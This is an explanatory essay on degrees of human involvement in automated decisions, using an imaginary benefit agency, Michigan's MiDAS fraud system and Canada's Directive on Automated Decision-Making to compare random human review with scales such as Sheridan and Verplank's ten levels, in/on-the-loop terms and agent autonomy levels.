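# Degrees of human involvement in automated decisions, and human review by random selection

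## What can a human add to an automated decision?

An automated decision system is software that produces, or largely determines, decisions about individual cases, such as whether a person gets a benefit, owes more tax, may enter a country or makes the shortlist for a job. Lawmakers who worry about such systems often require a person somewhere in the process. One way to do this is random human review, in which a person examines only some of the cases, selected at random with a set probability.

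The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that replaces or assists human judgement, from fixed rules to neural networks. A program that rejects everyone under 18 because a regulation sets that age limit is outside its scope, since applying the limit takes no judgement. The guide also distinguishes full automation, where the system makes the decision itself, from partial automation, where it gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. Most systems in public administration still serve mainly to inform, according to *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*.

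People can shape an automated decision before, during or after it is made. When designing the system, they choose the data, write or train the rules, and set the score at which a claim counts as suspicious. Someone may also take part while the system decides a single case, or check afterwards by auditing old decisions or hearing an appeal. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats these arrangements, points out that in a broad sense no machine ever decides alone, because people choose the question and act on the answer. In that sense, a promise that "humans remain involved" could refer to almost anything, including design work done years before the claimant applied.

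### In, on and out of the loop

Most terms for human involvement describe a person's role in a single decision. A human is in the loop if the system cannot make the decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the system decides by itself but the person can stop or change the decision. Humans are out of the loop if nobody contributes to the decision or can correct it while the system runs.

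Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An officer who must press "approve" before a payment leaves is a gate, even if she presses it four hundred times a day. An officer who has an hour to veto a payment that will otherwise go out is a switch. Crootof and colleagues, however, count both officers as "in the loop". Their definition does not require the officer to do any good, because laws often put people in the loop without making sure they can do the job.

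### One million claims

An imaginary agency uses software to decide 1,000,000 benefit claims a year. The program compares each form with tax and employment records, grants or refuses the claim, and computes a risk score. It marks 100,000 claims a year as high risk.

Benefit claims don't fit neatly into the usual advice on when to automate, because they are frequent and fairly standard, but a wrong refusal can cost a household its rent money. Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, argues that leaving humans out suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions in which a mistake does little harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, similarly allowed software to decide low-impact cases without direct human involvement but required a person to make the final decision in high-impact ones.

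If an officer spent one minute on every claim, the reviews would take about 16,700 hours, roughly the working year of ten people. An agency of this size could hire ten people, but a minute is long enough only to read a name and a recommendation, not to study the claim. Such a short review encourages rubber-stamping, in which officers approve the machine's outputs without examining them. At thirty minutes per claim, the total rises to 500,000 hours and more than three hundred officers, and the agency loses much of the benefit of automation.

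Instead of reviewing every claim, the agency can review only the claims that the software flags, those that claimants appeal, or a random sample. It can also combine these methods.

In targeted review, humans review the cases that a rule or model marks as risky or uncertain. Here it cuts the work to 50,000 hours, at half an hour per case, and directs those hours to the cases where problems seem most likely. But the software that makes the mistakes also determines which of them a person sees. If 2 percent of the 900,000 unmarked claims are decided wrongly, no officer sees those 18,000 errors, and the agency cannot tell from its reviews whether the true rate is 2 percent or 6 percent. Risk scores in benefit offices also tend to focus on overpayment, so a wrongful refusal may not count as a risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal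 data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that nobody should assume a system will pass unusual cases to a human, since many systems have no mechanism for doing so.

Review on appeal draws on what claimants know about their own lives, which no database holds, but they must learn of the decision, understand it and be willing to contest it. Appeals worked poorly in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the steps from court documents and interviews with attorneys. MiDAS searched the records for suspicious cases and sent questionnaires to an electronic mailbox that people might have had no reason to check. They had ten days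 to answer before a letter informed them of the fraud charge. They then had thirty days to appeal before the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most of the cases from those years had no human review at any stage.

Michigan eventually reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). An agency that relied on appeals alone would have assumed that nobody disputed any of those decisions. Compensation took even longer, with people waiting nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

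Under random human review, each claim has the same chance of selection (the review probability, p), regardless of its score or whether anyone has complained. If p is 1 percent, officers examine about 10,000 claims a year. At half an hour each, that takes 5,000 hours, or the work of about three officers. The sample will include unmarked claims and claims from people who would never appeal, roughly in proportion to their numbers. The agency can also set a higher p for marked claims, in line with the EDPS's advice to sample more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

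The EDPS has two complaints about sampling. The first is that it always comes too late, because reviewers look at decisions that have already taken effect. That is true of audits of old files, but the agency could draw its random claims before it pays out any money and hold those few back until an officer has signed. Baum and Laux make the general point that what matters is whether someone can intervene before the decision takes effect, not how much time passes. If nobody can, review may change how the system treats later cases but leaves the original decision as it was. The second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that people whose cases stay out of the sample may suffer mistakes that nobody notices.

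### What review can do for the cases nobody reviews

As far as direct correction goes, the complaint is right, and it is worth seeing by how much. Let the detection rate, d, be the chance that a reviewer who examines a wrong decision notices that it is wrong. If the software makes E wrong decisions in a year, random review catches on average

p × d × E

of them. Suppose that the agency has 12,000 wrong decisions among its marked claims on top of the 18,000 among the unmarked, so that E is 30,000. With p at 1 percent and d at 80 percent, officers examine about 300 wrong decisions and catch about 240. The other 29,760 stand. Had the same officers spent the same hours on 10,000 of the marked claims, where 12 percent are wrong, they would have caught about 960. As a way of fixing individual cases, random review is a poor use of their time.

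The argument for it therefore has to rest on the 990,000 claims that nobody examines. Those claims gain only if the reviews do at least one of the following:

1. measure the errors, so that the agency can repair the system;
2. supply judgements from which the system learns to predict what the reviewer would have decided;
3. change the behaviour of people who know that someone may review their case or their work.

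Measurement is the most familiar of these. If the officers notice that many of the wrong decisions in their sample concern people with two part-time jobs, because the software counts one set of wages twice, a programmer can correct the error for every such claim next year, and the agency can reopen the old ones. None of this happens automatically, so the EDPS asks for a set procedure for using a sample's findings in system updates and staff training.

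Michigan's experience roughly illustrates how human review can measure a system's error rate, though the cases were not selected at random. A review of about 22,000 unemployment fraud cases decided by computer alone found that 93 percent were wrong, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of harms from automated systems. The state then re-examined other cases, and a new law barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification. The re-examination also identified causes of error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 5 percent of the reversals there had been no overpayment, and therefore no fraud. Competent reviewers checking a small random sample in the system's first months would almost certainly have detected an error rate that high,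 though someone would still have had to act on the result.

An agency can also use the same reviews as training examples. With enough of them, a learning system can estimate what an officer would have decided on claims she never opened, and the agency can act on those estimates. Baum and Laux describe a related method called active learning, in which a person repeatedly labels the training examples about which the system is most uncertain. Under random selection, the system's uncertainty doesn't affect which claims the officer reviews. With either method, the estimates depend on the quality of the human judgements, so a system trained on hurried approvals will produce approvals of the same quality.

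Human review can help even when reviewers find no mistakes, because the prospect of review can change how people behave. A claimant who knows that an officer may ring her employer has a reason to report a second job. Employers who file wage records and contractors who maintain the software have a reason to take more care if their work may be randomly selected for review. This works only if people know about the reviews and have something to lose. Fear of review also does little to prevent honest misunderstandings or faults in the code that nobody suspects.

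### What people want from the human

So far the only measure has been the number of wrong decisions. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a human in the loop, some of which have nothing to do with accuracy, such as protecting jobs or slowing the machine down. Three aims are most relevant to random review: fewer errors, someone who answers for the decision, and respect for the person judged.

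A person who learns the relevant circumstances can also correct a decision that follows the general rule but is wrong for the individual. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical program that rates a treatment as safe on the assumption that transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. In the benefit office, the software might treat three missed appointments as unwillingness to work when the claimant was in hospital. Reviewers still miss many errors. In Michigan, 93 percent of the computer-only fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer had taken part. Human review may not account for the whole difference, since staff may have handled a different sort of case.

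Answerability means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences. An officer who has the power, information and time to decide can fairly answer for her decisions. But an organisation can also put someone in that role mainly to absorb the blame. The researcher M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this arrangement. Under random review, officers can answer for the 10,000 claims they examined, but whoever chose the software, set p and read the results has to answer for the other 990,000.

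Respect is the hardest of the three to reconcile with reviewing only a sample. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument. On the strong version, a decision about a person's life is more humane simply because a human makes it. An essay on Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, comes close to this view in insisting that litigants deserve a hearing from someone who can feel what losing benefits means. On the weak version, the human matters because her presence lets the claimant do things such as explain unusual circumstances or contest the result. If the strong version is right, the agency fails to give 990,000 claimants a year something it owes them, however accurate their decisions are. If the weak version is right, an appeal to an officer who listens might be enough, and random selection adds little for claimants who aren't selected.

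## How are degrees of human involvement ranked?

Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed many scales for how much a person contributes to an automated decision. Most run from a human who does everything to a machine that does everything. Two officers at the imaginary benefit agency are useful test cases for these scales. Ruth must approve each refusal before the letter goes out, and she does so two seconds after the software's recommendation appears. Omar has an hour to veto each refusal but has vetoed none in the past year. Both could stop a wrong refusal, but claimants would probably have received the same letters if the software had decided alone. A third officer, Ines, studies her cases properly but sees only a randomly selected 1 percent of claims.

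### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sound takes time to travel through water, so an operator on a ship could not steer a robot arm on the sea floor movement by movement and had to leave some choices to a computer on the vehicle. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide the work. In the wording that later became standard, they run roughly as follows:

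1. The human decides and acts without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its own criteria call for it.
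10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the human.

Ruth works at level 5, where refusals go out only if she approves them, and Omar works at level 6, where they go out unless he stops them. The step between these levels matters more than most because, if both officers fall ill, Ruth's refusals wait unsent while all of Omar's go out.

But an officer who rings the employer and reads the medical notes before approving is at level 5, as Ruth is. Omar's job has drifted to roughly level 8, since the computer refuses claims and he could find out about the refusals if he looked. A colleague at level 6 who read every file and vetoed one refusal in twenty would contribute far more judgement than Ruth does, although Ruth is nearer the human end of the scale.

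Ines's role as a whole has no level on this scale. A claim that she draws is at level 5, if it waits for her signature, and a claim that she doesn't draw is at about level 8. The agency's weighted average of 7.97 is meaningless because the levels are ranks, and the distance from 5 to 6 need not equal the distance from 7 to 8. Raising the review probability from 1 to 20 percent would change the number of claims at each level, but not the levels themselves. At level 9, which looks closest, the human also hears about only some cases, but the computer picks them by its own criteria, whereas Ines gets hers by lottery.

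A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. They advised designers to choose the levels first by their effects on the people involved, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

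Suppose the agency lets its software settle unmarked claims and holds the marked ones for Ruth. Its profile would look roughly like this. The ten levels mainly describe decisions, so the numbers for the other stages are rough.

| Stage | What the software does | Unmarked claim | Marked claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Fetches tax and employment records | 8 | 8 |
| Analysing it | Looks for mismatches and computes a risk score | 8 | 7 (Ruth sees the score) |
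| Deciding | Grants or refuses | 8 | 5 (Ruth must approve) |
| Acting | Pays, or sends the refusal | 8 | 8 |

"Level 5" alone would not have shown that Ruth has a say at one of the four stages, and that everything she knows when she presses the button comes from the two stages before it. If the software has attached another person's wages to the file, taking ten minutes over the approval won't help unless she checks the wage records herself.

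### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a coarser scale with three steps. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched technical literature for the origin of its terms and found "human in the loop" in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Engineers had probably used the phrase in conversation since the 1940s. They meant a control loop. In missile fire control, for example, the target moves, and the operator sees the gap between target and sight, corrects it and looks again.

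Early researchers on these systems regarded the operator as a troublesome component. Birmingham and Taylor, whose 1954 paper many later engineers cited, observed that people adapt to whatever machine they operate. This helped designers, because a good operator could make a bad system work. It also made people hard to model mathematically, because an equation that described one person at one machine would not hold for another pairing. Birmingham and Taylor wanted the human's task to be as simple as an amplifier's, and Birmingham preferred to replace the human with a machine part wherever feasible.

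"Out of the loop" appeared in print in 1963, when Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, mentioned it as one of several catchphrases already in use. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is from 2000, in work on touch-feedback devices for a virtual museum, where "on" seems to have referred to hands on the surface of an object. By 2011 the phrase was being used for people who monitored software as it planned drone missions.

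The three terms became a ranking in the argument over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, used them in much the same sense as for benefit claims, with a command to fire in place of the approval button. It already recognized the problem that Omar illustrates, and counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that it made no real difference. That correction is sensible, but it means the ranking no longer describes only who is allowed to do what, since somebody has to judge how good the supervision is.

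Critics also objected to the other end of the scale, "out of the loop". Anderson and Fort cite Hammes, who argued in 2020 that it is misleading to say such a weapon works without human input, because people still design, build, position and program it. People can therefore agree on the facts about a weapon and still disagree about whether a human is in its loop.

The vocabulary reached civilian policy largely through the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in 2019. In those guidelines, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, while a human on the loop can intervene in the system's design and monitor its operation. The group also popularised "human in command", which means someone can oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether to use it at all. Under these definitions Omar is in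 the loop, because he can intervene in every refusal. He would be on the loop according to a guest column in Clinical Leader (2026), which uses "in the loop" only for systems that need a human decision before an output becomes final. Ivanov recommends a human either in or on the loop for complex decisions with serious ethical stakes, so an agency following that recommendation could choose Omar's veto over Ruth's button without explaining why.

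Anderson and Fort list eleven published meanings of "human in the loop", from an operator whom engineers hope to replace to anyone involved in a computer system in any way. They think the problem is more than careless usage, because the terms combine two pictures of the human, as a part of the machine and as its overseer. Engineers who see the human as a part want to remove that part as soon as they can. A scale built on that picture measures how dispensable people are, which is a strange basis for an ethics of human involvement. They also doubt that being "in command" helps much in practice, since the manager of a factory with AI throughout its production line cannot deal with every fault by switching the AI off.

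The confusion over what "human in the loop" means is a stronger argument against the term than its origin in gunnery. A gunnery term can acquire an acceptable meaning in a welfare office, and many technical words have moved further from their original use. But when an agency tells claimants that a human is in the loop, they can't easily tell which of the term's eleven meanings it intends.

As a replacement, Anderson and Fort propose to rate people's part in the community that produces a technology. The IGP scale has three dimensions, each with a score from 1 to 3:

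- Inclusion runs from a person whom anyone could replace, through one with experience of several activities, to one around whose skills and circumstances the community builds the technology.
- Guidance runs from a tester whose use the system merely registers, through a trainer whose suggestions the developers adopt, to a designer.
- Persistence runs from a brief contribution, through one that lasts until the project reaches its goals, to one that carries over into other projects.

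The 27 possible ratings range from IGP111, the lowest, to IGP333, the highest. Crowd workers who label training data are rated between 111 and 113. Safety drivers of self-driving cars are rated 112 or 113, even though they count as "in command" under the European definition because they can press a red button to stop the car. Anderson and Fort consider them in command in name only, because they had no part in making what they supervise.

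Ruth and Omar would also score badly, perhaps IGP112 each, which seems right. Unfortunately, a conscientious officer who read every file would also score badly if their suggestions never reached the programmers, while a developer who had never met a claimant could get 333. The scale shows how an organisation treats the people around its technology. It was not designed to show whether anyone looked properly at a given claim, and Anderson and Fort care more about the reflection that goes into a rating than about the exact number. Ines would get a 2 for guidance if her findings led to repairs, whether she saw 1 percent of claims or half.

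### Danaher's 256 procedures

The philosopher John Danaher took a different approach in a 2015 essay for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Instead of drawing up a ladder, he counted the possible arrangements. His subject was "algocratic" procedures, meaning public decisions in which an algorithm plays some part, and he divided the work of a public agency into four tasks:

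- sensing, or collecting data;
- processing, or organising the data and relating it to the agency's goals;
- acting on the result;
- learning from what happened.

A tax office, for example, collects returns, selects which ones to audit, carries out the audits and penalties, and then tries to improve the process the following year. Danaher allowed four arrangements for each task: humans do it alone (1), humans and software share it (2), software does it under human supervision (3), or software does it alone (4). This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible procedures, each identified by a row of four numbers. A fully human office is [1, 1, 1, 1].

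One of his real examples comes from the Massachusetts registry of motor vehicles, whose software compared the photographs on driving licences. When two faces looked too similar, the software automatically sent letters revoking both drivers' licences. Processing and acting were both at 4. If officials alone work out what went wrong each year at the benefit agency, an unmarked claim would be [4, 4, 4, 1] and one of Ruth's claims would be [4, 3, 4, 1].

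Systems with the same total across the four numbers can raise different levels of concern. [1, 3, 1, 3] and [3, 1, 3, 1] have the same total, but Danaher worries much more about [1, 3, 1, 3], because there the software takes over the analysis and the learning. In [3, 1, 3, 1], the software collects data and carries out decisions, which is mostly routine work. Keeping the four numbers separate is an advantage over single-number scales, on which an agency that automates its filing can look as automated as one that automates its judgement.

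Danaher borrowed the method from the political philosopher Christian List, who mapped possible voting procedures and then ruled out those that broke certain democratic conditions. Lawmakers could rule out decision procedures in a similar way. If they banned full automation of any task, 81 of the 256 procedures would remain, since each task would have three arrangements left. Ruth and Omar have different numbers on the ten-level scale, but both would satisfy such a law, because Danaher's 3 covers approving the software's analysis as well as a residual power to intervene.

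Danaher called his coding crude and his taxonomy experimental, and he set aside differences between kinds of decision. Ines's reviews show another limit, because they could count as supervision for the claims she draws, or as human learning if the agency uses them to repair the software. The learning slot suits random review better than anything in the older scales, but a 1 in that slot doesn't show how many cases the humans learn from.

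### Canada ties the human to the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has legal weight inside the federal government and covers decisions such as benefit claims and admission to the country. It starts from the harm a wrong decision could do. A department fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting score determines one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more human involvement.

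The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required a final human decision and specific points for human intervention from Level III upward. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table paraphrases the wording on human involvement from the consultation draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The binding text may differ in detail.

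| Level | Score, as share of maximum | Likely effects | Human involvement in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief, easily reversed | Software can decide alone. People take part in quality assurance and can override decisions |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Same as Level I |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, possibly lasting | A human makes the final decision, after checking the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override it |
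| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | Same as Level III |

The four levels have only two degrees of human involvement, one for Levels I and II and another for Levels III and IV. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page last updated in May 2026, explains how a system is placed in either group. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for up to 55 of those points and the type of decision for only 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to reduce the risk, such as consultation, data checks and audit trails. If a department earns at least 80 percent of those 77 points, it may deduct 15 percent from its risk score.

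If the benefit agency has 93 risk points, or 55 percent of the maximum, its system is at Level III and a human must make the final decision. With 62 mitigation points the agency gets the deduction, which lowers its score to about 79, or 47 percent of the same maximum. That moves the system to Level II, where the software can refuse claims by itself. Good audit trails may well make wrong refusals rarer, but they don't give a claimant the human decision that Level III would have required. The instructions also contain an odd rule that a department must select the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer. This denies the department credit on the mitigation questions but makes its system look safer on the risk questions.

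A claims system that reordered work to put active claims first is an example of the lower end. It has a score of 30 and is rated Level I in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, with no requirement for direct human involvement.

Ruth would have met the 2023 requirement at Levels III and IV, which did not limit how quickly a human could make the final decision. The draft is better on this point, because under it an auditor could ask how anyone checks a refusal for accuracy in two seconds. Omar is harder to place. The more natural reading is that the software makes the final decision, so his role is acceptable only at Levels I and II, but a department might argue that he makes the decision by letting the hour pass.

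The draft comes closer to fitting Ines's case than any of the older scales. Human involvement in quality assurance at Levels I and II could easily mean reviewing a random sample. The draft also tells departments to record human overrides and use them to find and correct problems, which would give her findings a use. But it doesn't specify what share of cases to review or how to choose them. A department that drew 1 percent of its claims at random would comply, and so, it seems, would one whose staff looked at a few convenient files each spring. The Government of Canada's guide to the Directive's scope treats a decision as partially automated when the system makes it and an officer then reviews it. If an agency used random review, the decisions selected would therefore count as partially automated and the rest as fully automated, even though the same software made them all.

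### When the system takes many steps

All these scales are easiest to apply to a single decision. An AI agent pursues a task through a series of actions, choosing each in light of the last. At the benefit office, an agent might read the form, ask the claimant for a missing payslip, query a wage database, write to the employer, draft a decision and arrange the payment.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank such systems by the role left to the user:

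- L1, operator: the user directs every action and the agent helps on demand.
- L2, collaborator: user and agent plan and work together, and the user can edit the work or take over at any point.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission.
- L5, observer: the user can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch, but has no other means of taking part.

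Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at L2, the coding agent Devin at L4 and The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, at L5. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for such systems, compares the roles in their ranking with those in an earlier one by Morris and colleagues (2023). In the earlier ranking, the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a human calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the same word for a human whom the agent calls on while it runs the project, so a company that advertises "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either arrangement.

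Work from 2026 mostly builds on these ideas. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts the five roles and requires stricter governance at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes its own five levels, AL0 to AL4, and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

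When an agent takes many steps, approval of the last one may come too late to correct the others. Suppose the benefit agent takes 40 steps per claim and each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 go right is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 percent, so about a third of claims contain at least one wrong step. An officer who approves only the final payment sees the result of all 40 steps but can no longer undo some of them, such as a letter that told an employer about a fraud inquiry. If she had to approve every step instead, a million claims would need 40 million approvals. Even at Ruth's two seconds each, that would take about 22,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about thirteen people.

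L4 is a compromise between those extremes, but, as with targeted review, what the human sees then depends largely on whether the system detects a problem. Feng and colleagues list disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an open problem at L4. That problem describes Ruth's case, but the scale still ranks her with every other approver. Omar falls between L4 and L5. Unlike someone with only an off switch, he can stop one refusal without shutting down the system, but the agent never has to wait for him.

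L4 could also include Ines, though perhaps by accident. Users can set the conditions under which an agent must seek approval, and an agency could make one of those conditions a random draw. It would then have to specify whether it was drawing claims or steps. If the draw picks 1 percent of claims, Ines can follow 10,000 of them through all 40 steps. If it picks 1 percent of steps, about a third of all claims get some human attention, by the same arithmetic as before, but the officers see 400,000 isolated actions and may never learn how any claim turned out. An agency using either draw would be at L4, as would one whose agent asked permission before every payment.

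## What do the rankings leave out?

Every ranking orders designs by how much human involvement they have. We learn little from this about Ruth, who approves each refusal within two seconds, or about Omar, who may veto refusals but never does. Other scholars classify involvement by kind, based on what would happen to a decision if the person were absent, whether outsiders can tell that a person took part, how often the machine needs a human answer, and what the person is there to achieve.

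### What happens without the person

Baum and Laux, who compared the two main roles to a gate and a switch, define them by what causes a decision. Let P be a decision process, such as settling a benefit claim, and let H be a person. Slightly simplified, their definitions run as follows:

- H is in the loop of P if and only if P cannot produce an effective decision without H's contribution.
- H is on the loop of P if and only if P always produces an effective decision by default, but H could intervene to prevent, change or override that decision, or to change P itself.

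"By default" covers every run in which nobody outside the process steps in. They call the first role constitutive and the second corrective. The word "effective" matters for Ruth, whose software drafts the refusal before she sees it. The draft changes nothing for the claimant until she presses the button, so she is in the loop.

Approval and veto are neighbouring levels on the ten-level scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between them. That is why Ruth's refusals would wait if she were absent, while Omar's would go out if he were.

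It is harder to say what Omar would add if he read every refusal, found them all correct and vetoed none. Claimants would get the same letters if he had read none of the refusals. Baum and Laux accept that he would make no causal difference to any letter, but they think he would still certify the letters, because he would have stopped a wrong one. Two officers with identical records can therefore differ in whether they would stop a wrong refusal, and the agency finds out only when one comes up.

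Neither causal role guarantees that anyone does the job well. Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously, and in a position to intervene, to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. They treat overseeing as an on-the-loop role. Ruth's clicks are part of the process, so they don't make her its overseer. If the agency also gave her that job, she might lack critical distance from her own work. Where one person has to do both, Baum and Laux suggest adding someone independent who looks at patterns across many decisions. An officer who reviews a random sample could be that person.

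On-the-loop involvement can happen at different times:

- In the synchronous mode, the person can intervene before the individual decision takes effect. Omar's hour is an example, and so is a batch of decisions that waits overnight for review.
- In the asynchronous mode, the person looks at past decisions, perhaps in a weekly audit, and changes how the system treats later cases.
- In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the system acts, watches the results and revises the limits.

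Emergency braking in a self-driving car is an example of the anticipatory mode. The car brakes too fast for anyone to overrule it, but someone who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes still has some control. If nobody could change the setting later, Baum and Laux would count it as ordinary design.

All these labels depend on where one process ends and the next begins. A car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route unless she overrides it. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is to move the lift to a requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared. If the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. A benefit agency could similarly define its process as "benefit administration" and claim a human in the loop because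 somebody signs the monthly payment run.

### Whose judgement it is

People in the same causal position can differ in how far their judgement is their own. Baum and Laux call the relation between person and machine complementary if the person could in principle have reached the same judgement independently, and hybrid if the content of the judgement depends on how the machine represents the case. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the evidence has a complementary relation to the software. A surgeon who relies on a display to mark tissue boundaries she could not otherwise perceive has a hybrid relation to it. The distinction is a matter of degree, and either relation can occur in or on the loop.

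Their most troubling example is a doctor who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Through long use, she has learned to recognise danger the way the system does, and she still assesses patients that way even when she overrides it. Hybrid judgement may be excellent for surgery, but it is a weak check on a system because an overseer needs some ability to assess the system independently.

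Ines studies a random 1 percent of claims, and what she reads first could greatly affect her judgement. If she opens the payslips before the recommendation, her judgement is mostly her own, but if she works from a summary the software wrote, she may repeat its mistake in good faith. All the scales would give her the same rating in both cases.

### What outsiders can see

Claimants usually know only what they read in the letter or hear from the person at the counter. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, therefore distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. The table shows the four combinations, with one of the paper's examples for each.

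| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity: a traditional court hearing | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk at a motor vehicle office who has no authority to depart from the rules |
| No human appears to be in the loop | Faux automation: a food delivery robot that workers in Colombia steer remotely | Full automation: a lottery |

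A skeuomorph is a design feature, such as the shutter click of a phone camera, that imitates an older version of the thing. The clerk is a real person, but her presence at the counter suggests a power to make exceptions that she doesn't have, so pleading with her is wasted effort. With faux automation, users who believe that software removed their post from a social network blame the software, although a human moderator may have made the mistake.

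Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also worry about public debate, because citizens can't decide whether they want an automated service if they don't know whether they already have one. The researchers find it hard to imagine a good case for hiding the human permanently. Their closest analogies are firing squads and unsigned court opinions, where the purpose is to conceal who decided.

Ruth is hard to place. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a person as in the loop only if she has meaningful influence over particular cases, though moving a file up the queue can be enough. Ruth has more authority than the clerk because she can hold back a refusal. But a claimant who trusts her signature gets little human attention, much as the clerk's customers get little discretion.

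Real systems can also fall into several cells at once. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that telephoned businesses to make bookings and sounded human enough to deceive the person who answered. Google later admitted to the New York Times that a human started about 25 percent of the calls and stepped in during about 15 percent of the rest. By that account, people took part in roughly 36 percent of calls. The table doesn't record this share, so no single cell describes Duplex. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that both involvement and its appearance have degrees, which they set aside to keep the model simple.

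### How often the machine needs an answer

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies designs by the questions the software puts to the human. It borrows the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In the paper's model the human is the oracle, though she doesn't have to be right or even consistent.

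A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of outcomes open. A program that asks questions and ignores the replies therefore makes no real queries. The power to stop the program doesn't make a query real either. This definition gives three set-ups that involve a human, in addition to those that don't.

| Set-up | What the human does | Example: planning a car journey | Where it is likely to fail |
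|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Lets the program finish or stops it | Accepts or rejects a single route | Fatigue, undue trust in the machine, lack of courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | Answers one real query, and the answer is the output | Picks one of several routes | Unclear display, too little time, a biased judgement with no backup check |
| Involved interaction | Answers several real queries, possibly without a fixed limit | Works out times, stops and type of route with the program | Unclear roles, accumulating fatigue and bias, many exchanges that change little |

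Each set-up corresponds to a mathematical notion. In trivial monitoring, the program computes a total function, so its result depends only on the input, and the human can do no more than prevent it. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole problem into one question whose answer solves it. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program may ask repeatedly and compute between answers.

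Ruth and Omar can fall into the same category under this scheme. If the claim stays undecided when Ruth withholds approval, she can only stop the program, which is trivial monitoring, like Omar's veto. If the claim is granted when she withholds approval, her answer selects the outcome and the set-up is endpoint action. Baum and Laux distinguish the two officers by what happens when they do nothing, and Chiodo and colleagues classify them by what happens when they say no, so an agency that describes its officers needs to report both.

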